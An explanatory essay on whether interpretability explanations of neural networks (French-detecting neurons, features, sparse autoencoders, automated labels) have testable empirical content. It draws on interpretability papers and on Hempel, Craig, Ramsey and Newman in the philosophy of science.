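# Whether interpretability explanations of neural networks have testable empirical content

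## What an explanation of a network can claim, and what would refute it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, through small corrections over many examples. Nobody writes a procedure for the network to follow, so researchers can have a working network without knowing how it works. They explain it using terms such as "feature" and "circuit", which appear nowhere in the network's specification. It is not obvious whether any observation could show these explanations to be wrong, that is, whether they have testable empirical content.

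### From input to output

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, the transformer. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer takes these lists as input and adds its results to them. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each token separately. At the end, the model converts the lists into probabilities.

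An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero:

a = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the rescaled list, w and b are learned, and σ is the curve. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that token. More generally, an activation is the number or list of numbers that any part of a network computes for a given input. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied range from about 12,000 neurons to about 524,000.

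A few more terms recur throughout the field.

- A **feature** is a quantity computed from activations that an explanation treats as a unit with a meaning. It can be one neuron's activation or a combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, while the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they looked at. (Usage varies: they themselves keep the word "feature" for the property of the text.)
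- A **probe** is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe may use only one neuron, training it amounts to finding the neuron that best separates French from other text.
- A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to an explanation, carries out a task. In an image classifier, units for wheels, windows and car bodies might feed a unit for cars.
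- An **intervention** changes an activation while the network runs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of taking an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and pasting it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris to Rome, that part of the network matters to the difference between the prompts. Deleting an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, is called ablation.
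- An **untrained network** has the same design and random weights, so it has learned nothing and can serve as a control. Suppose a method produces a heatmap showing that a classifier recognised a cat by its ears. If the method draws the same heatmap for a network with random weights, the heatmap is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

### What is left to find out when every weight is known

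Unlike most scientists, interpretability researchers have complete data about what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know the weights in advance, observe exactly, and can repeat any experiment perfectly. For a single input, they can write out every step of arithmetic from the first token to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. An explanation therefore adds no facts about the computation that didn't already follow from the weights.

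An explanation of a network can be wrong even though the weights and the input already determine the output. Similarly, someone who bets that the millionth digit of a huge product is a 7 can lose, even though arithmetic already determines the digit. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by inspecting half a million neurons, or run more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An explanation is useful because it lets a person predict, from a few sentences, what the network will do on inputs that no one has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Many explanations also concern more than the network. If an explanation refers to French text, for example, the weights alone do not settle whether a text is French, because that is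 a fact about the language.

The empirical content of a claim is the set of observations that would show it to be false. A claim that has any such content is falsifiable, which the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s as the mark of a scientific statement. Some claims have more content than others. "This neuron has something to do with language" rules out no observation, while a single French token with an activation of 1.9 would refute "This neuron's activation is above 2 on every French token." Calling it "the French neuron" also rules out nothing until someone specifies when it should be active or what it should do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which collects virtues for choosing between explanations, includes a numerical counterpart to content called precision. Precision is the average log-probability that an explanation assigns to the data if the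 explanation is true, and it is high when the explanation concentrates probability on few outcomes.

### Four claims about one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on text in several European languages and found single neurons that are active on French. Here are four claims a researcher might make about such a neuron, from safest to riskiest.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It is active on these examples. | A rerun of the same examples in which it is inactive |
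| It is active whenever the text is French. | Any French passage on which it is inactive |
| The output depends on it. | Ablation that leaves the model's predictions on French text as good as before |
| Changing it will change the output language on unseen prompts. | New prompts on which the model, after the change, carries on in the original language |

Since runs repeat exactly, only a recording error could overturn a claim about listed examples. But a pattern inferred from those examples can still be wrong. For one neuron in their smallest model, Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the strongest activations, and 16 of the top 20 fell on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". The same neuron also fires on many unrelated phrases, such as "prime factors". All 20 examples are genuine, but a reader who inferred from them that this was a neuron for German beauty would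 be mistaken.

The claim that the neuron is active "whenever the text is French" extends beyond the list to text nobody has checked. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, which refutes "only when the text is French" but not "whenever". Gurnee and colleagues remark that such exceptions in some sense "prove the rule" about the neuron's main role. This reply makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone fixes the permitted exceptions beforehand, because any stray activation can otherwise be counted as one. "Active on French text and on names associated with France" is a new claim, and activity on a Portuguese recipe would count against it.

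A neuron can get a high summary score as a detector of one thing and still respond often to something else. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles when tested against random other tokens, but paper titles made up less than half of what it fired on. The rest were section titles. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Proving this for a neuron that seems to detect French would require defining what counts as French, then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

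Whether the output depends on the neuron is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, its prediction error (its loss) on French text rose by 8% on average. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely rose. Almost any change inside a network shifts the output slightly, so saying that the output "depends" on a neuron rules out almost nothing. The claim that ablation raises the loss on French by at least 5%, and on other languages by less than 1%, is specific enough to test, and the result from the largest model refutes it. The claim should also specify what value replaces the neuron's activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses zero, while *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), a study of neurons for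 German text, uses the neuron's average activation.

The riskiest claim predicts what the model will write on new prompts after someone sets an activation to a value it would not have taken by itself. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on Google's Gemma-2-9B. The researchers changed a feature instead of a neuron, using a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild activations from a few active features in a large learned set. They compared 1,000 English sentences with their French translations, looked for the features whose activation differed most, and added that difference to one feature while the model continued 500 other English prompts. A language-identification program classed 85.2% of the continuations as French, compared with 62.6% when a version of the model trained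 to follow instructions was asked in words for French.

That prediction could easily have failed, so its success is evidence for the explanation, though slightly weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Chou and colleagues tried three features at each layer and reported the best, so the 500 prompts used to test the feature were also used to choose it. The French continuations were also less close in meaning to their prompts than those obtained by asking for French (0.395 against 0.477 on a similarity scale).

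Claims of this type do fail. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) contains 70 questions in each of 32 languages, with a score that combines answering in the target language and answering the question. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing a whole set of language-specific neurons scored 96.5 for French, against about 67 for written instructions. For Tibetan, the same method scored 7.6, against 33.5 and 38.2 for instructions. *LangFIR* (2026) also warns that neuron-based steering can be unreliable because one neuron may encode several concepts. Neither the Gemma nor the Llama result shows that changing a single French neuron would switch the language, and the 0.2% figure gives some reason to doubt it.

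### The complaint of 2020

Much early interpretability work made claims that ran little risk of being refuted. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition, especially on attractive pictures, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. It based this argument on two popular lines of work.

Saliency maps are heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Leavitt and Morcos pointed to a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which many methods for making these maps produced nearly identical results after the researchers replaced all of a model's weights with random ones. The maps also often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. People find edges striking, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected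 the network. In other experiments, volunteers predicted a network's answers little or no better with saliency maps than without them.

The other line of work described networks through single neurons. One well-known example was a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it and found that the network's ability to label sentiment barely changed, which shows that a neuron can closely track a property even when the network's output hardly depends on that neuron.

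Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to make an untestable hypothesis testable. They began with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which nothing could refute because "foundation" has no fixed meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist and do nothing. A better prediction is that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy on images containing a feature, such as curves, will fall in proportion to how selective the ablated neuron is for that feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case ablating the combination should do more damage than ablating any single neuron. The two experiments could then provide evidence against either hypothesis.

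They still called intuition an indispensable first step. Researchers have since made the same complaint about newer methods. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from many of the field's main laboratories, wrote that treating hypotheses as conclusions had "regrettably been commonplace" in mechanistic interpretability. Their suggested remedies include predicting activations on other inputs, predicting unusual failures, and replacing part of a network with a handmade substitute.

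### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

By then Ayonrinde and Jaburi had also made falsifiability part of a definition of the field. They count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They mean to define one kind of research, not to suggest that other work is worthless.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the neural network itself, which outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software around it, which picks tokens and may call on tools or other models, belongs to the system. An explanation based on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer is system-level. A model-level claim about French would be "the probability of French words will rise" rather than "the model will write in French", which also depends on how the software picks tokens.

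An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate a failure of this condition with the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The claim puts causes and effects in the right order, but the aether does not exist. The condition is hard to check in networks because nobody can observe directly whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions, it would be close to miraculous for its entities to be fictions. This argument makes the ontic condition depend on successful prediction, and it weakens wherever rival explanations predict equally well.

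*Causal-mechanistic* explanations go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which increases their average spacing" explains a rod's expansion this way, while "the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A correlation, such as "the neuron is active whenever the text is French", doesn't give a mechanism either. The claim that changing the neuron switches the language gives a cause and an effect, but it is still not enough because it omits everything the later layers do in between.

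*Falsifiable* gets the least discussion of the four conditions. In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain it as yielding testable predictions, citing Popper. As a yes-or-no condition, it is easy to meet. A complete trace of one run concerns only the network, mentions only activations that exist and leaves no gaps, and anyone can check it by running the input again. The trace arguably satisfies all four conditions, yet it rules out nothing about any other input, whereas an explanation that covers inputs nobody has run yet could be refuted by running them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such traces are typically not good explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

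## Why a definition alone predicts nothing

A researcher who explains a network with a new term must first define the term. Experiments can refute claims that use the term, but not the definition itself. Logicians and philosophers of science studied this difference for much of the twentieth century, mostly with physics and psychology in mind. Most of their results apply to networks too, because they concern how new terms relate to old ones in any theory.

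### Two conditions on a definition

A stipulative definition adds a new term to a vocabulary that people already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes two conditions that the traditional account places on such a definition. *Eliminability* requires every statement containing the new term to be provably equivalent to a statement in the old vocabulary. *Conservativeness* requires any old-vocabulary statement that is provable with the definition to be provable without it.

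Nobody should be able to learn anything about the moon just by deciding how to use a word. If "raimex" means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being (the encyclopedia's example), then raimexes are certainly rational, but whether any exist is still an open question.

A definition that equates a new term with an old expression meets both conditions. In any proof that uses the term, we can replace it with the old expression on every line. The definition then becomes the statement that the expression equals itself, which needs no support, and the rest is a proof in the old vocabulary. Predictions must be stated in the old vocabulary because they concern things that people can already check, so any prediction we can prove with the definition we can also prove without it.

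For a network, the old vocabulary covers the inputs, weights, activations and outputs, and the arithmetic that connects them.

### One feature made from two activations

Suppose two activations, a1 and a2, determine an output y:

y = 3a1 + 4a2

A researcher defines a feature F as a weighted sum of the two:

F = 0.6a1 + 0.8a2

This definition rules out nothing, because F would have a value on every input even if the output were 7a1 − a2 or the weights were random. F is shorthand for 0.6a1 + 0.8a2 and can always be replaced by that expression.

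"The output depends on the activations only through F" is a different kind of statement. It means that whenever two inputs give the same F, they also give the same y. That is true here, because y = 5F. But now suppose the output contains one more term, which stays at zero until a1 exceeds 2:

y = 3a1 + 4a2 + max(0, a1 − 2)

Two runs are enough to refute the claim about this second network.

| a1 | a2 | F | y in the first network | y in the second network |
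|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |

The claim also predicts the result of an intervention. Raising a1 by 0.8 and lowering a2 by 0.6 leaves F unchanged, so y should not change either. This holds in the first network, but in the second, y rises by 0.8 from any starting point where a1 is already above 2. The equation y = 5F is easier still to refute, because a network with y = 6a1 + 8a2 would satisfy "only through F" but not the equation.

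Each of these claims can be stated without the letter F. "Any two inputs with the same value of 0.6a1 + 0.8a2 give the same output" has the same content as the version that uses F, and the same two runs would refute it. The empirical content comes from the claim about the output, and the definition only makes that claim shorter.

### Definitions that contain a claim

Some statements that look like definitions make predictions because they are not conservative. Consider "Let N be the neuron whose ablation raises the loss on French by at least 5%." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition of a name is legitimate in classical logic only if we can already prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Without such a proof, anyone who accepts the definition can derive that the network has exactly one such neuron. This claim uses only the old vocabulary, and it may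 be false. A researcher who has already ablated every neuron and found exactly one that fits can use the sentence as a harmless definition, but until then it is an unsupported hypothesis.

Carl Hempel, in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), analysed a less obvious case, in which scientists fix a term by two tests. Suppose researchers adopt these rules for the term "French neuron":

1. If they record a neuron while the network reads, it is a French neuron just in case it is active on French text and inactive on other text.
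2. If they ablate a neuron, it is a French neuron just in case the loss on French rises by at least 5%.

Each rule by itself looks like a convention about words. Together they imply that ablating any neuron with the right pattern of activity will raise the loss by at least 5%. This is a prediction, and it no longer contains the term "French neuron". A neuron that fires only on French but barely changes the loss when ablated would refute it. Hempel remarked that such pairs of rules combine a stipulation of meaning with an assertion of fact, which people often take to be quite separate. A researcher who finds a counterexample has to drop or change one of the rules.

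### The theoretician's dilemma

If every claim about F has an equivalent without F, it is unclear why anyone should use the term. Hempel illustrated the problem with specific gravity. The rule "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere can float. Specific gravity is a thing's weight divided by its volume, and a physicist can use it to state a better law: a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This law covers all solids and liquids, including both exceptions. Yet the physicist could have compared the two weight-to-volume ratios directly, without introducing the term.

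The psychologist B. F. Skinner had made a similar argument against theories of inner states. In his view, an event that an experimenter can control causes some inner state, which causes behaviour. If each link determines the next, the event determines the behaviour, and psychologists may as well study that connection directly. Hempel turned this reasoning into a dilemma in which theoretical terms are unnecessary if they fail to connect observations with other observations, and also if they succeed, because a law that connects the observations directly can then replace them.

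The term "specific gravity" is easy to remove from a theory because it has an explicit definition. Many scientific terms are only partially linked to observation, so the argument for removing them relies on a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953. It shows that even undefined terms can be removed without losing any deductive consequences stated in the remaining vocabulary.

Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* gives a short proof. Since the theory is a formal system, a program can list all of its consequences and keep only those in the old vocabulary, S0, S1, S2 and so on. This list is not yet a usable set of axioms, because there may be no way to tell whether a given sentence will ever appear on it. Craig therefore repeats each sentence a number of times that records its place. S0 stays as it is, S1 becomes "S1 and S1", and S2 becomes "S2 and S2 and S2". The repetition does not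 change what a sentence implies, and it lets anyone check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies, running the program to that place on the list, and comparing the repeated sentence with the one there.

The theorem applies to any theory whose consequences a program can list, and to any division between old and new terms that a mechanical test can make. Hempel thought that any scientific theory yet considered could meet these conditions, provided its links to observation can be expressed as definite statements. The theorem covers only deductive consequences.

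Few people have wanted to use the resulting theories. They have infinitely many axioms, and Craig himself wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Ketland adds that building one requires having the original theory first, and he quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the method "bizarre trickery". Bas van Fraassen also objects that removing words from a theory doesn't remove its subject matter, because a sentence can contain only observational words and still be about unobservable things, as when someone calls a blood cell red.

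Most of these complaints do not apply to a neural network, which makes the dilemma harder to escape there than in physics. Researchers do not need Craig's construction, because the weights and the rules of arithmetic already form a complete theory of the computation in the old vocabulary. That theory is finite, and because it came first, it does not depend on any explanation added later. Van Fraassen's objection also has little force, since every activation can be inspected. The only complaint that still fully applies is that nobody can take in the complete theory.

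### Ramsey sentences

In 1929, Frank Ramsey suggested another way to do without theoretical terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes it, one writes the theory as a single sentence, replaces each theoretical term with a variable, and puts "there are some things such that" in front. The resulting Ramsey sentence has the same consequences in the observational vocabulary as the original theory. This equivalence assumes classical logic and variables that range over properties and relations as well as objects. Hempel observed that the method avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter", because the Ramsey sentence still asserts that they exist.

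A Ramsey sentence can be much weaker than the original. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* takes as its example "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John," which is true of the physicist and the singer. Replacing "grandfather" with an unspecified relation gives "There is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John," which would be true even if they had been strangers.

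Suppose a researcher claims that the output depends on the activations only through some quantity, without saying how to compute that quantity. The second network is a counterexample to the claim about 0.6a1 + 0.8a2, but no network is a counterexample to this one, because the quantity could be the output y itself. Calling the quantity F adds no testable content, since a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences. The claim "the output depends only on F" therefore rules out nothing unless something restricts what F can be.

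Rudolf Carnap used Ramsey's idea to separate what a theory asserts from what it stipulates. He took the Ramsey sentence as the factual part. The other part is the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory", which he regarded as a rule for interpreting the theoretical terms. The difficulty, according to the encyclopedia, is that on the standard account of truth, a Ramsey sentence can be true while the theory is false. If a biographer had named the wrong grandfather, there would still be some relation between the two people, but no convention about the word "grandfather" would make the biographer right.

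### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people know the qualities of their own perceptions but only the structure of the world that causes them. On this view, as Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain, a person could know formal properties of a relation such as "denser than" but not what being denser is. For example, they could know that if A is denser than B and B is denser than C, then A is denser than C. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Demopoulos and Friedman brought his reply back to attention in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Newman's argument runs as follows.

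1. On Russell's view, all that science can establish is that some relation among unperceived things has a certain structure, W.
2. In logic, any set of pairs is a relation. Nothing else has to connect the members of a pair.
3. Let W be the structure of a family tree of seven people. Take seven teaspoons, match each one with a person, and pair two spoons whenever the first person is a parent of the second. The spoons now stand in a relation with structure W.
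4. The same procedure works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members.
5. So "some relation with structure W exists" says nothing about the world except how many things are in it.

Newman thought this could not be right, because whether matter consists of atoms is a question for evidence and does not follow from the number of objects. His argument assumes that the variable for relations ranges over every set of pairs, and that the claim does not otherwise restrict which relation it concerns.

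Restricting Russell's claim to *important* relations would not help, because on his own theory we know only the structure of these relations. All the candidates share that structure, so we have no basis for ranking them by importance. Requiring a "real" relation does not help much either. Newman imagined four objects, with the first linked to each of the other three. If the first is named with a Latin letter and the rest with Greek letters, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" is real and has exactly the required structure.

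Scientific theories also contain observational words, and a Ramsey sentence leaves these in place. Demopoulos and Friedman argued that the Ramsey sentence still adds little to the theory's observational consequences, because if the theory is consistent and those consequences are all true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of things. Ketland showed that this is slightly too strong. A Ramsey sentence is true exactly when one could add relations to the actual world that make the theory true without changing the observational facts. In infinite domains, true observational consequences do not guarantee that such relations exist.

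One counterexample he cites concerns the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the theory, some number has property T, 0 lacks it, and whenever a number lacks it, so does the next. No property of these numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Yet every consequence of the theory that is only about the order of the numbers is true.

In a finite domain the exception disappears, and Demopoulos and Friedman's claim holds as they stated it. A network that computes with limited-precision numbers on texts of limited length has only finitely many states, so the finite case applies here. If an explanation describes inner quantities only as "some quantities, related like this", that description adds nothing to its testable consequences except a requirement that the network have enough states. Researchers have since proved a related theorem about matching algorithms to networks.

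### What the replies are worth for a network

Hempel rejected the conclusion of his own dilemma because the dilemma assumes that theories exist only to connect observations deductively. Scientists also want theories to be economical, to support inductive predictions and to suggest new research. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* recounts that Hempel later considered the essay's underlying picture of theories "misleading". In that picture, a theory is a formal system joined to observation by rules of interpretation. The three replies do not depend heavily on that picture.

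Economy carries over best, since the length of the complete description is the reason anyone wants an explanation. With two activations F saves next to nothing. But suppose 1,000 activations feed 100 outputs. Listing how each output depends on each activation takes 100,000 numbers. If all the outputs depend on one weighted sum, 1,000 numbers define the sum and 100 more give its effect on each output. This saving is possible only if the claim about the outputs is true. For a network with unrelated weights, the researcher could still define the sum, but would need the 100,000 numbers as well. So a shorter description is evidence of a fact about the network, provided it is accurate and its length includes the definitions. (Measuring economy in bits makes this comparison exact.)

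A theory can have accurate consequences even if part of it contributes nothing, as Hempel showed with a mock theory of learning. The theory combines well-confirmed generalisations about how animals learn, the axioms of a non-Euclidean geometry with their terms uninterpreted, and the rule "if these axioms hold, the generalisations hold". It implies all the facts about learning, but the geometry adds nothing. An explanation of a network can have the same fault. For example, a researcher might report three ablation results with a story about the model's "intentions" that implies them. If the story predicts no further results, it has no content beyond those three.

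Hempel's argument from induction uses a miniature theory in which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also ignites at 30°C, so it bursts into flame in warmer air. The theory gives no observable sign that is sufficient for being white phosphorus, so nothing about flames follows deductively from the other five signs, and Craig's replacement for the theory contains only logical truths. A chemist who found all five signs in a sample would still reasonably conclude that it was white phosphorus and keep it away from warm air, but would need the term "white phosphorus" to make that prediction. Other philosophers disputed the argument for years, partly because inductive support does not always pass along a chain of inferences as deductive proof does.

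A fully specified network differs from the phosphorus example because its weights fully determine the computation. Researchers still have to generalise from the runs they have made, and a term like F guides them, though it may also mislead them. The two small networks behave identically on inputs where a1 never exceeds 2, so any number of such runs will support y = 5F. At (3, 0), a researcher using that formula will predict 9, but the second network will give 10. Researchers need induction here because of their own limits, not because the specification is incomplete. Claims about something outside the network, such as which texts are French, are an exception, and Hempel's argument applies to them in its original form.

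He also argued that open-ended terms help scientists extend a theory. If "temperature" simply meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, nobody could speak of the temperatures at which mercury freezes or boils without changing the definition. Scientists instead treat the reading as one sign of temperature and add others later. F is defined by two particular weights, so it belongs to one network, but researchers can look for "the French feature" in the next model too if the term means whatever tracks French and pushes the output towards it. Each sign they add also adds a claim, as with the two rules for French neurons.

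The usual reply to Newman is to restrict which properties and relations count. In Ketland's version, a theory should assert that there are *natural* relations with a certain structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and others proposed similar restrictions. Ketland warns that this reply requires accepting "natural" as a basic notion and assuming from the start that the world is divided into natural kinds. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people know only structure.

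Newman's objection is easier to answer for networks than for Russell's unperceived world. Ketland notes that the objection does not apply if reality comes with a definite list of basic relations, because a claim that *those* relations have structure W can easily be false. A network's specification provides such a list by stating which units feed which others and with what weights, so anyone can check a claim about that wiring. But most explanations refer to quantities that the specification does not list, and the objection applies when an explanation leaves open how to compute them.

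Restricting the permitted quantities can then restore the content. Suppose the claim is that the output depends only on some *weighted sum* of a1 and a2. The first network satisfies this. In the second, while a1 is below 2, the output stays constant if a1 rises by 4 and a2 falls by 3. Above 2, it stays constant only if the two change by equal and opposite amounts. The only weighted sum that stays constant under both changes is always zero, but the output varies. The claim is therefore false for the second network, even with the weights left unspecified.

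The choice of weighted sums can be justified without a judgment about what is important. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can use such a quantity directly. But this does not prove that every quantity worth naming is a weighted sum. When a search for a feature among weighted sums fails, the network may not contain the feature, or it may compute it in a form that the restriction excludes.

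Lewis also proposed a stricter way to give a term content in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), where a theoretical term refers to whatever fills the role that the theory describes, and only if exactly one thing fills it. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, stress that if a second theory independently picks out what fills the role, the identity between the two can be deduced and doesn't have to be stipulated. They use the stock philosophical example of pain. If pain is identified in everyday psychology as the one state with a certain role, and neurophysiologists find that the firing of certain nerve fibres has that role, then it follows that pain is the firing of those fibres.

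A researcher could argue in the same way that the French feature is the one quantity with a given role, that a particular weighted sum of activations has that role, and that the feature is therefore that weighted sum. The argument fails if the weighted sum does not have the role or if another quantity also has it.

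## Learned features and the labels given to them

A layer can have thousands of activations, too many for researchers to pick out useful weighted sums by hand. They usually train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to choose these sums, called features, and then have a language model write a label for each one. This often produces tens of thousands of labeled features. Researchers need to test separately whether the features describe the network and whether the labels describe the features.

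### How a sparse autoencoder makes a vocabulary

Much of the field gave up on using individual neurons as the vocabulary for explanations because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. This can work if only a few of the concepts are present in any one text. In a 2023 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues therefore described features as an overcomplete basis, a set of vectors that outnumbers the neurons, and used a sparse autoencoder to learn such a set.

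Let x be the list of activations at one place in the network for one token. The autoencoder has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of f are the feature activations, one for each term in the vocabulary. Each feature also has a column in W_d, which is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts W_e, W_d and the constants b_e and b_d over many tokens to make this loss small:

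L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty, on the right, grows with the total activation of the m features and pushes most of them to zero on any token. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

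Suppose x = (3, 4) and the decoder has three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features reconstruct x exactly, as does an activation of 5 on the third feature alone. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 1.4 for the pair and 1 for the single feature, so the single feature has the lower total loss. Reducing its activation to 4.9 lowers the total slightly further, because the penalty falls by 0.02 while the reconstruction loss rises by only 0.01. Autoencoders with this penalty therefore tend to underestimate activations, and many newer designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

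The formula for a sparse autoencoder's encoder explicitly defines each feature, and an explicit definition predicts nothing. Training an autoencoder will produce a set of features for any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights.

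### Rebuilding, meaning and use

People who say that a sparse autoencoder has "found the model's features" may mean that the features reconstruct the activations, that they have meanings, or that the network uses them. Any of these claims can be true when the others are false.

To test how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, researchers run it on new text, measure the distance between x and x̂, and substitute x̂ for x in the running network. The substitution raises the network's prediction error, and how bad the increase looks depends on the scale used. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 normally, 3.0 with the reconstructed activations, and 12.5 with every activation at that layer set to zero. On a scale from the zeroed loss to the normal loss, the autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, but a language model with a loss of 3.0 is much worse than one with a loss of 2.5. Perfect reconstruction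 would show little by itself, since a list of the neuron activations also achieves it. A claim about reconstruction has empirical content when it specifies both a maximum error and a maximum number of active features per token.

A low reconstruction loss is no evidence that the features have meanings, because its formula does not refer to what a text is about. The evidence has to come from labels. If a feature means "French text", someone who knows only that label should be able to predict which new passages will activate it.

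Interventions can test whether the network uses a feature. Raising a feature's activation by 2 changes x̂ by twice that feature's column, so an experimenter can add the same amount to x and continue the run. Chou and colleagues turned English continuations into French this way. A feature could correlate perfectly with French text and still fail such a test, as the sentiment neuron did. An ablation that doesn't change the network's behavior is harder to interpret for a feature than for a neuron, because the information the network uses may be in the remainder that the autoencoder leaves, x − x̂.

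### How a second model tests a label

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the describing and validating for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 doing both jobs. Researchers have since applied the procedure mostly to sparse autoencoder features. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version that goes like this:

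1. Run the network on web text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Take the passages with the highest activations, add others sampled in proportion to their activation, and mark the active tokens.
3. Show the marked passages to a language model, which writes a label.
4. Build a test set from two top passages, two sampled in proportion to activation and ten random ones. Shuffle them and leave out the marks.
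5. Give the label and the test set to another language model and ask which passages will activate the feature.
6. Compare its answers with the recorded activations.

The judge never sees the activations, so a good score is evidence for the label if the judge could not have done as well without it. In this test set, if none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on active and inactive passages, which gives the same judge 50%.

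van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four tests in current use.

| Test | What the judge has to say | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token | Correlation with the true activations (chance: 0) |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | How reliably active passages rank above inactive ones (chance: 0.5) |
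| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | The same, for marked tokens (chance: 0.5) |
| Purity | How well ordinary passages fit the label, from 0 to 2 | How consistently the passages that fit have the highest activations |

Van der Ben and colleagues found mean simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705, depending on the text collection, and mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 for Pythia-160M, a small language model. So the average label is informative, but far from a full account of when its feature is active.

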